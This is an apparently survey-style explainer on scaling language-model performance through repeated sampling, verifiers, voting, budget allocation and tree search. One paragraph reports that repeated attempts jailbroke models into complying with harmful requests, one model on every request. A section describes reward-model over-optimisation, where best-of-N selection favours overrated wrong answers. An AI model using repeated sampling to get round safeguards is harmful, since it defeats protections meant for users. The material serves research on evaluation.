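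Coverage rose on all five tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% on SWE-bench Lite with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Much smaller models also improved over 10,000 attempts. Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But all eight Pythia models stayed at zero on CodeContests. Repeated attempts could also be cheap at 2024 prices. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 with five attempts per issue, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same agent software, solved 26.7% for $51 with one.

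For most models and tasks, the curve came close to

coverage ≈ exp(a × N^b),

with a and b negative. The negative logarithm of coverage then follows a power law in N, which means that each doubling of the attempts shrinks it by the same proportion. Once coverage is high, this logarithm is nearly equal to the uncovered share, the fraction of problems that no attempt has solved. The fit was looser than the familiar scaling laws for training, and on the Lean problems Llama-3-8B-Instruct didn't follow it closely.

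### Where the power law comes from

If failure on each problem shrinks exponentially, it is odd that the average over problems shrinks so much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the hardest problems. What matters is the density of solve rates near zero, or how thickly the problems crowd together at very small values of p. If that density behaves like C × p^(α−1), then for large N

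uncovered share ≈ C × Γ(α) × N^(−α),

where Γ, the gamma function, only contributes a constant. An α of 1 means that solve rates are spread evenly near zero. A smaller α means that more of the problems are extremely hard.

A rough argument gives the same exponent. After N attempts, the model has solved nearly every problem whose solve rate p is well above 1/N and almost none whose solve rate is well below it. The uncovered share is therefore close to the share of problems with p below 1/N, and integrating the density from 0 to 1/N gives (C/α) × N^(−α). As N grows, this cut-off falls towards zero, and the remaining failures come from a different, harder group of problems. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the uncovered share is exactly 1/(N + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved and 99 leave 1%. By contrast, 9 attempts at a single problem with an even chance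 of success leave a 0.2% chance of failure.

Halving the uncovered share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, where α is the exponent. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) estimated α at 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, which means halving the uncovered share takes nearly 8 times as many attempts. For the DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite, they estimated α at 0.12, which means it takes about 320 times as many.

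Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential improvement on individual problems using the Pythia models' attempts at MATH. They found the same improvement in repeated attempts to jailbreak other models, meaning to make them comply with harmful requests, of which there were 159. They also proved the converse of their result, that under mild conditions a power law in coverage implies this kind of density near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports the explanation. It complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so its compliance rates were not concentrated near zero, and the attack's failures fell faster than any power law.

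None of this explains why solve rates should cluster near zero in the way a power law requires. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to report a pattern as striking as a power law. The power law therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems, and it may not hold for another set. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) also derives a power-law decay, from a statistical model based on memorization.

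Extending such a curve beyond the data is risky. A problem with no success in 100 attempts might have a solve rate of one in 1,000 or of zero, which would lead to very different coverage at 10,000 attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding more problems to the benchmark does not remove this uncertainty if each gets the same limited number of attempts. To forecast further, a researcher has to assume a shape for the distribution of solve rates across problems.

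On very hard problems, extra attempts can soon stop adding many new solutions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 difficult mathematics problems. One run solved 29% on average, and all 32 together solved 46%. They would have solved practically all of the problems if each had been equally hard for the model. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points, and the last added 1.5. Epoch AI then sampled ten of the unsolved problems and ran GPT-5 100 more times on each, without success. It guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, though it could not rule out very slow growth. A problem that needs ten steps, each with an even chance of success, would take about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one solution. These figures apply to 2025 models, and a stronger model has a different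 set of problems that it almost never solves.

### Making the attempts differ

More attempts help only if they differ. The variety usually comes from temperature, a number by which the sampling routine divides the token scores before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token, so 100 attempts are little better than one. A higher temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often, but it also makes mistakes more likely, so the best setting depends on the task and the number of attempts. Temperature alone may not produce much variety in the answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* examined 256 answers to each of 500 problems and found that the 256 typically amounted to about 13 different answers.

 

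Changing the prompt can add another kind of variety. Suppose that each attempt with prompt A has a 20% chance of solving a problem in one half of the set and no chance in the other half, while prompt B has the same rates with the halves swapped. With either prompt, 10% of attempts succeed on average. Ten attempts per problem with prompt A would solve about 45% of the problems, but five with each prompt would solve about 67%. Brown and colleagues, who relied on temperature alone to vary their attempts, cite AlphaCode, an earlier programming system that also varied descriptive tags in its prompts.

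The same arithmetic applies when a second model takes some of the attempts. Iyengar proves that, with a perfect verifier, giving some of model A's attempts to model B raises coverage only if B does better than A on the problems that A still fails. The exact condition weights each problem by (1 − p)^N, where p is A's solve rate, so problems that A solves easily hardly count, and B's overall accuracy isn't enough to determine whether adding it helps.

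Models tend to fail on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. If their failures were unrelated, mixing the two would add about 5 points of coverage, but Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 points. Agents also share failures. All 175 systems that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 issues.

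Epoch AI found a similar overlap when it pooled its FrontierMath runs from many models. Together the runs solved 165 problems, or 57%, and 140 of these were solved by at least two of the six groups of runs. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved one problem that no other group had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, solved 14 such problems. Access to new information probably added more newly solved problems here than a change of model did.

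### Spreading a budget over many problems

A user with hundreds of problems and a fixed budget also has to decide which problem gets the next attempt. One rule is to keep trying a problem until an attempt passes the check, then move to the next. Meir and colleagues instead propose Reset and Discard, in which the system tries every problem once, discards those it has solved, and repeats with the rest until the budget runs out.

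The first rule gets stuck on hard problems. A problem with solve rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, and when α is below 1, the average of 1/p over all problems is infinite. The number of solved problems then grows only in proportion to the budget raised to the power α. At an α of 0.34, doubling the budget yields about 27% more solved problems. Under Reset and Discard, the number of solved problems grows in proportion to the budget itself, as long as fresh problems remain.

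Reset and Discard works because a failure is evidence that a problem is hard. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an untried problem has a one in two chance of being solved on the next attempt. After one failure the chance is one in three, and after eight it is one in ten. Meir and colleagues prove that, whatever the distribution of difficulty, moving on after every failure is the best strategy among those that use repeated independent attempts. The proof doesn't cover attempts that learn from earlier failures.

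Reset and Discard was compared with solving one problem at a time by replaying recorded attempts in random order. On HumanEval, with a small Llama model and as many attempts as there were problems, Reset and Discard solved 63.7% of the problems, compared with 9.3% for solving one at a time. With five times as many attempts, the figures were 88.4% and 39.8%. On 266 issues from SWE-bench Lite, Reset and Discard took 922 attempts to solve 25% of the issues, and solving one at a time took 16,165.

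These savings are large partly because the baseline is poor. A simple alternative, allowing at most ten attempts per problem and stopping at the first success, takes about 530 attempts on 100 problems from the toy mix. Ten rounds of Reset and Discard take the same number and solve as many problems. With rounds, though, nobody has to choose the limit in advance, and whenever the budget runs out, it won't have gone mostly to hopeless problems.

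Both rules need a verifier to decide when to stop, and if it accepts a wrong answer, the problem leaves the queue unsolved. Meir and colleagues simulated a verifier that accepts 8% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of right ones. With a budget averaging one attempt per HumanEval problem, Reset and Discard covered 54.3% of problems, compared with 24.9% for the other rule. With a budget averaging five attempts, it covered 81.0% and no longer had a lead.

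### What coverage leaves out

High coverage doesn't guarantee that the right answers can be picked out, and the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers can widen with more attempts. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the best of their selection methods, which included majority voting, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. In the 500-problem data from *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), at least one attempt was right for nearly nine problems in ten. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found a similar gap outside mathematics, when models had to locate items on a computer screen. Eight samples raised coverage by 5.1 to 11.0 points over a single answer, while choosing the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points.

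Some of the right answers are also lucky guesses. Someone who guesses at random ten times among four options will pick the right one at least once in 94% of cases, which is why *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its coverage results. Short numerical answers can also be guessed, though less easily. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) listed the 1,000 most common answers in MATH's training set and submitted the whole list for each of the 128 test problems, without reading the problems. The list included the correct answer to 73% of them. A thousand attempts by Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97%, and ten of its attempts followed by 990 guesses from the list covered 91%.

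Pythia-160M's rise to 57% is weak evidence of hidden mathematical ability, because all the Pythia models did worse than the list. Yona and colleagues read ten correct answers from the largest Pythia model and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. The reasoning of stronger models on easier problems looks much better. Brown and colleagues read 105 reasoning traces in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the expected answer on GSM8K, and judged over 90% of them sound.

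One remedy, proposed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), is to count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. At scale, another model has to judge the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such judges by planting errors in solutions. Two of the judges mainly responded to whether the answer agreed with the steps. Their scores fell when only the final answer was wrong, and rose again when the same wrong answer ran through the whole solution. Problems whose answers are hard to guess avoid much of this difficulty. FrontierMath's answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so Epoch AI could repeat its runs with little risk of counting lucky guesses as successes.

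## Choosing among attempts with a verifier that makes mistakes

Nearly every rule for choosing among attempts sometimes prefers a wrong answer to a right one. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much current models could gain from better choices. On Terminal-Bench 4, a newer version of the command-line test, GPT-6 Astra scores 13.0 points higher when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds than when the model has only one attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 20.9 points higher. A rule that always chose a successful attempt when there was one would achieve these full gains.

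### Four ways to choose

A majority vote submits the most common final answer. It takes almost no compute beyond the attempts themselves, but it works only where answers are easy to match, which excludes most programs and proofs. It typically fails by submitting a popular wrong answer. More attempts don't correct this, because the vote converges on the answer the model writes most often. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), a vote among 10,000 attempts by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on an AIME exam was no more accurate than a vote among 50. The same thing happens with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, where Iyengar puts the vote's accuracy near 43% even when coverage reaches 98%. On roughly half of the problems, the right answer eventually appears but some wrong answer appears more often.

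Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A wrong program passes if its bug appears only on inputs the tests leave out. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a function that should return the positive numbers in a list. One model's version also turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

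Programming tasks often come without tests, so a model has to write them, and its tests can contain the same misunderstanding as the program. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined programming tasks with a false premise, using 64 candidate programs per task. On one benchmark, increasing the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often the system chose a wrong program when a correct one was available. On another, it reduced that rate modestly.

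A trained scorer, or reward model, reads the problem and an attempt and gives the attempt a numerical score. Developers train it on answers of known quality, such as solutions people have marked right or wrong. Under best-of-N, the system submits the attempt with the highest score. The scorer errs when a wrong answer has the features it learned to associate with right ones. A system can also use the scores as weights in a vote, adding up the scores of all attempts that share an answer. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that weighting still fails if the model rarely or never produces a correct attempt.

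A language model can also act as a judge. It reads the problem and the attempt, writes out a check, and ends with a verdict such as "yes" or "no". The system can repeat the check and average the verdicts into a score. Judges err mostly by overlooking mistakes. Zhao and colleagues built a deliberately difficult test from solutions that their own system had found hard to judge. GPT-4o recognised only 31% of the wrong solutions as wrong and o1-preview 69%, though both models date from 2024.

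### A formula for success

Iyengar derives an exact formula for a system that accepts or rejects each attempt, then submits an accepted one at random. If it accepts none, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure. For a given problem, let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

A new attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = τp. It is wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). The total chance of acceptance is therefore

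s = a + f(1 − p).

If the attempts are independent, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of N is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any accepted attempt is right with probability a/s, and picking one at random leaves that probability unchanged. So

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Take a problem that the model solves on 10% of attempts, with a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then a = 0.09 and s = 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135. Success is 9% with one attempt and 51% with ten. However many attempts the model makes, success never passes a/s, which is 67%. This limit is the precision ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are right. Halving f raises it to 80%, and an f of zero removes it:

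| Attempts | f = 5% | f = 2.5% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 51% | 56% | 61% |
| 100 | 67% | 80% | 99.99% |
| Ceiling | 67% | 80% | 100% |

With a small budget, the three verifiers perform almost equally well. Iyengar proves that false accepts can lower success by at most N × f, so they matter little until there are many attempts. The last column shows why proof checkers, which have almost no false accepts, are valuable. Rejecting some right answers means the system needs more attempts, but it lowers the ceiling only if f is above zero, because then a smaller share of the accepted answers is right.

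The ceiling also depends on the model. Among accepted answers,

right : wrong = (τ/f) × (p/(1 − p)).

The verifier in the example is 18 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, but the model produces nine wrong answers for each right one, so the verifier accepts two right answers for each wrong one. The same verifier has a ceiling of 95% on a problem that the model solves half the time, and a ceiling of 15% on one that the model solves 1% of the time. An accepted answer is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where a user would most want extra attempts.

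Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same limit by a different route. They describe a verifier by J = τ − f, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index. A system that samples until the verifier accepts something needs 1/s attempts on average. When nothing restricts how far selection may shift the output from what the model normally writes, the system falls short of perfect success by

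(1 − p) × (1 − pJ/s).

In the example, that means 7.4 attempts on average and a shortfall of one third. The shortfall also depends on how far the output may shift when that limit is tight, but levels off once the limit is loose enough.

A verifier's strictness should depend on the number of attempts. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a model estimates the probability that each proposed code change is correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting a change only if its probability was at least 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct changes and the system had nothing else to submit. A lenient threshold worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one worked better with four or more.

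For a whole benchmark, the formula has to average over problems with different values of p, τ and f. Iyengar estimated these from a small sample and forecast success with up to 8,192 attempts. With a simulated verifier on MATH and CodeContests, the average error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a power law without a ceiling. With real tests on CodeContests, the advantage was much smaller, 2.1 points against 2.8. The formula assumes that attempts at one problem are independent, so it can be inaccurate when many of them repeat nearly the same mistake.

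### Why more judges can lower precision

Taking the majority verdict of several unreliable judges works well if each judge makes different mistakes, but it can do worse than a single judge if they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose each judge accepts the most plausible 60% of wrong answers 75% of the time, and the other 40% only 5% of the time. One judge then accepts 47% of all wrong answers. A majority of very many judges accepts 60%, because it accepts all of the plausible ones and none of the rest.

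Suppose also that 90% of right answers always pass and the other 10% never do. The majority then accepts no more right answers than a single judge. If the model is right on 40% of attempts, asking more judges lowers the precision ceiling from 56% to 50%. Iyengar proves that, in general, a majority of k verdicts lowers the ceiling exactly when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. If each judge instead had a 60% chance of accepting any given right answer, a majority vote among many judges would accept almost all right answers, and the ceiling would rise despite the extra false accepts.

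Real judges showed both patterns. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7% with one call. The share of right answers accepted rose proportionally less, from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though its average hardly moved, and final success changed by no more than 0.3 points. On the science questions of GPQA, nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call did, and slightly more right ones. Success improved by 1.2 points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

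Buvanesh and colleagues separate the errors that repetition can correct from those that it can't. For a right attempt and a wrong attempt at the same problem, let q be the chance that the wrong one scores at least as high. They write

q = q² + q(1 − q),

where q² is the squared bias and q(1 − q) the variance. If the wrong attempt wins half the time, each term is 0.25, and averaging more scores may settle the order correctly. If it wins every time, the variance is zero and the squared bias is 1. The verifier is then perfectly consistent and always wrong.

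They tested two fairly small open models that judged their own answers, with 128 attempts per problem. More checking generally reduced the variance, but the bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the ranking error that would remain as compute grows. Their method, SCORPIO, scores attempts four at a time in a single prompt, then shuffles the groups and averages the results. Its best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the strongest alternative's on competition mathematics and puzzles, and about the same on code. Across all the tests, the accuracy of the selected answers was still on average 14.3 points below coverage.

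### Weaker models and false accepts

Stroebl and colleagues were the first to state clearly that false accepts limit repeated sampling whatever the compute budget. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming tasks with few tests per task. The original tests served as the verifier. To find out which accepted programs were correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain the same tasks with many more tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

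Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong if they came from a weaker model. This limits how far a cheap, weak model can replace a stronger one by making more attempts. If the stronger model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes. This was true of many models in the study when compared with GPT-4o.

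Iyengar found that only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed HumanEval's original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. These figures are values of f, the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder for a fixed set of tests to catch. Suppose the weak model is right 5% of the time, the strong one is right 85% of the time, and the tests accept every right program. With these values of f, 22% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

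Adjusting the acceptance threshold partly fixes this problem for trained scorers. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from the 8B version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted each threshold to accept 90% of right answers. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so anyone who changes the model generating the attempts has to measure the false accepts again.

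A program with a hidden bug can also do more harm than no program, so Stroebl and colleagues awarded one point for a right program, subtracted c points for a false accept, and gave zero if nothing passed. At c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though the calculation ignored the compute used. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. With a small penalty, it varied between models. False accepts increased only gradually for the Code Llama models, so many more attempts were worthwhile.

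The success formula explains why the best number of attempts can be small without being zero. On a single problem, the ratio of right answers to false accepts stays the same, so further attempts are either always worth making or never worth making. They are worth making if the precision ceiling is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. But a set of tasks contains both easy and hard problems. The model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so most later attempts go to hard problems with low ceilings.

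In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts regraded solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. Of the passing solutions, 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts to pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. The share also rose when two language models did the grading, but their estimates were about half the human figure or less. A developer who relied on such judges to estimate false accepts would set the ceiling too high.

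Better tests can reduce false accepts. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a model that searches for valid inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. One such input revealed an error in a program that had passed all of a benchmark's tests. Published coverage figures based on incomplete test suites also count some false accepts as successes.

### Over-optimising a trained scorer

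Another problem with best-of-N is that it picks the highest-scoring answer rather than stopping at an acceptable one. With enough attempts, that may be a wrong answer that the scorer greatly overrates. When this happens, accuracy rises at first as attempts increase, then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat it as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores. Right answers have mean μ(r) and standard deviation σ(r), and wrong answers have μ(w) and σ(w). The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies at roughly

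mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln n).

With few attempts, the means matter most. As n grows, the standard deviations matter more, because they multiply a term that keeps increasing. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer eventually overtakes the best right one. Setting the two expressions equal gives the approximate point where this happens:

n* = exp[(μ(r) − μ(w))² ÷ (2 × (σ(w) − σ(r))²)].

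For example, suppose right answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 23 attempts if the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.4, but at about 270,000 if it is 1.2. Whether over-optimisation matters in practice can therefore depend on a small difference in spread, which is hard to estimate from a few attempts. The estimate also leaves out how many of the attempts are right. Accuracy may peak at a number of attempts other than n*, which only marks where the highest right and wrong scores are equal.

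In this model, accuracy keeps improving with more attempts, without over-optimisation, if right answers have a higher mean score than wrong ones and at least as much spread. But the error rate falls roughly as a power of n, the number of attempts, which is much slower than the exponential fall with a perfect verifier. If right answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, accuracy falls at first and recovers later.

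Yano and colleagues tested this account by using six reward models to score 10,000 recorded attempts for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, the combination that leads to over-optimisation. They also tried a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The rule fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean represents right answers, and stops after n* attempts if the other is wider. With a reward model that was especially prone to over-optimisation, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer attempts on the affected problems. It did not improve accuracy on the others, where stopping early can only lose right answers.

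The limit for best-of-N is therefore the precision among the highest-scoring answers, which may be higher or lower than the precision among all accepted answers. Iyengar found both outcomes with a score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for language-model judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single call to a judge.

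### The case for more checking

The strongest evidence that more checking helps comes from Zhao and colleagues. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 200 attempts at each question and then checked its own answers, up to 50 times each. If the leading candidates had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs. These are the numbers of questions it got right:

| Questions | One attempt | Vote among 200 | Checking 200 |
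|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one exam (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Voting among 1,000 attempts was no better than voting among 200 on most of these sets. At least one of the 200 attempts was right on 11 of the 15 AIME questions, and checking picked a correct answer on eight of those. Each figure comes from a single run, and 15 questions is a small sample, but the gain of 22 questions over voting on LiveBench Reasoning is less likely to be luck.

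Checking attempts can find a right answer that a vote would miss. On one AIME question, the right answer, 601, appeared in only one of 200 attempts, while the wrong answer "1" appeared in 124. The attempt with 601 averaged 98% across its checks, compared with 76% for the best-scoring wrong answer and 36% for "1".

Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions with at least one right attempt, the system chose correctly more often as the pool of attempts grew. Accuracy might have fallen instead, because more attempts give the verifier more chances to err. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer with clear and complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. In the contest that Yano and colleagues describe, the best right answers here seem to have pulled ahead of the best wrong ones.

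How the model checked solutions also mattered. Without the comparisons between close candidates, the system solved only 457 of the MATH questions, fewer than the vote did. Differences between two solutions show where one of them may be wrong, and models find mistakes more easily when given the likely location. The model also rewrote each solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs before judging it. On a set of older AIME questions, this reduced the share of wrong solutions it accepted from 12% to 7%, and the share of right ones it rejected from 11% to 7%.

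*FineVerify* (2026) also makes checking easier, by dividing the questions given to agents that search for information into smaller ones. For every candidate answer, the verifier looks up evidence on each smaller question and combines the results into a score. This improved accuracy for two models on four benchmarks and kept helping as the number of attempts grew. Outside evidence can help the verifier catch an error that a model would repeat from its own knowledge.

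Developers can also combine different verifiers into an ensemble. Their individual errors can cancel out, provided the verifiers don't all prefer the same wrong answers. To decide how much weight to give each verifier, developers usually want a set of answers known to be right or wrong. *FUSE* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need these labels, which may not exist for new problems. Weaver's uneven results suggest that an ensemble still needs testing on the kind of question it will be used for.

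### Dividing a budget between solving and checking

Checking attempts can cost far more than generating them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that fully checking each of 200 attempts at an AIME question 50 times would produce about 130 million tokens and cost about $650. Discarding weak candidates after a few preliminary checks lowers the cost to about $200, and also using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier lowers it to about $12.

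Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether a user with a fixed budget should pay for these checks or make more attempts and take a vote. For S attempts with V checks each, they measure compute as

C = S × (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to the length of an attempt. For their trained verifier λ was 2, so an attempt with 32 checks cost 65 times as much as an attempt alone. Earlier comparisons had ignored this cost. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, checking seemed efficient because it matched the vote with a quarter as many attempts. When they included the cost of the checks, it needed eight times as much compute to match the vote's best result, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%.

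Voting also did better than checking at small budgets with other models and subjects. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to write long reasoning traces, checking needed four times as much compute to match the vote on AIME 2025, and improved on it by 2.5% with 16 times as much. Checking helped more on hard problems. With the Llama model on the 2024 AIME, it almost doubled the vote's best score, but used 256 times as much compute. The verifier's quality also mattered, since training the model to check reduced the compute needed for a given result by up to a factor of 16.

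A user with a budget large enough for checking still has to divide it. For the Llama model on MATH, Singhi and colleagues fitted

best S ∝ C^0.57 and best V ∝ C^0.39.

One study concludes that the number of attempts should generally grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per attempt. With ten times as much compute, for example, a user should make about 3.7 times as many attempts and check each one about 2.5 times as often. The user needs enough attempts to be likely to produce a right answer, and enough checks to recognise it.

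Iyengar found that no fixed division works everywhere. An adapted version of this rule came within 0.05 points of the best allocation on MATH-500, where extra verdicts didn't help, but lost 1.2 points on GPQA. Using only one verdict per answer lost 2.6 points on GPQA, and always using nine was never the best choice on either benchmark. Iyengar recommends first running a small trial on problems with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 attempts at each. The success formula then estimates how much a user would gain from another attempt, a different model or an extra check. Allocations chosen this way came within 0.8 points of the best ones on new problems, even where the formula's predicted success rates were several points off. The trial problems must resemble the ones that the system will face.

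## Searching over partial solutions and revising drafts

A verifier can also guide a system before it finishes an attempt, as in search over partial solutions. In revision, the system starts from a finished draft, looks for faults in it, and writes a better one.

### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions open. It needs a process reward model, which is a model trained to score the steps of a solution and not only its final answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, used a version with N partial solutions and a width of M:

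1. Sample N first steps.
2. Score each partial solution with the process reward model.
3. Keep the N/M with the highest scores and drop the others.
4. Sample M next steps for each survivor, which brings the number back to N.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed.

A vote weighted by the scores then picks one answer from the finished solutions.

The danger is in step 3. Suppose a model is asked how likely it is that two dice both show a six, given that at least one does. The right answer is 1/11, because 11 of the 36 possible rolls contain a six and only one contains two. In 70% of attempts the model begins with step A, "one die is a six, so only the other one matters", which leads to the wrong answer 1/6. In the other 30% it begins with step B, "count the rolls that contain a six", and then reaches 1/11 two times out of three. A single attempt is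 therefore right 20% of the time.

Now suppose the scorer gives A 0.8, because it reads smoothly, and B only 0.4. With N = 4 and M = 2, beam search samples four first steps and keeps two. Step B survives only if the model wrote A at most once in four tries, which is rare. The table gives the chance that at least one finished solution is right, with M = 2 throughout:

| Method | 4 solutions | 16 solutions |
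|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 59% | 97% |
| Beam search, scorer prefers B | 71% | 99% |
| Beam search, scorer prefers A | 8% | 2% |

Search does better than independent sampling with a good scorer and far worse with a bad one. Extra compute doesn't help when the scorer is bad, because a larger sample nearly always contains enough A steps to fill every place. With independent sampling, most of the finished attempts end in 1/6, so a vote would choose that wrong answer. But the right solution is still among the attempts, and a better check on the finished work could find it.

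### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search never returns to a branch it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search can, because it keeps the whole tree along with a record of how each branch has done. Each node is a partial solution, and the system repeats four steps:

1. Select. Starting from the problem, follow the most promising step at each node until reaching a node with no continuations yet.
2. Expand. Have the model write one or more next steps, and add them to the tree.
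3. Evaluate. Score the new nodes with a reward model, or complete the solution and check its answer.
4. Back up. Use the result to update the visit counts and average scores of every node on the path back to the start.

"Most promising" has an exact meaning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, build on the rule from AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. At node s, the search takes the step a with the highest value of

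Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average score the search has found after taking step a, and P is the probability the model gives to that step. N(s) counts visits to the node, N(s, a) counts how often the search has taken step a from there, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term grows for a step when the search takes other steps from the same node instead.

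In the dice example, let c be 1 and let the average scores stay at 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. After 14 visits to A and one to B, both values are about 0.98, with B slightly ahead, so the search goes back to the branch that beam search would have thrown away. If step 3 checks final answers instead of relying on the scorer, A's average falls with each failure and the search returns to B sooner. The basic method takes more time because each pass uses the statistics from the one before, so the passes have to run one after another.

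### Where step scores come from

A process reward model learns from solutions whose steps carry labels. People marked every step in PRM800K, a well-known early dataset, but *StepWiser* (2025) considers this much human work infeasible for larger and harder collections. A method called Math-Shepherd replaced the people with sampling. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model complete it several times, and sets

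label of the step = completions that reach the known answer ÷ completions sampled,

as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains. If three of five completions succeed, the label is 0.6. In the dice problem, step A would get 0 and step B about 0.67, so a scorer that learned from these labels should prefer B.

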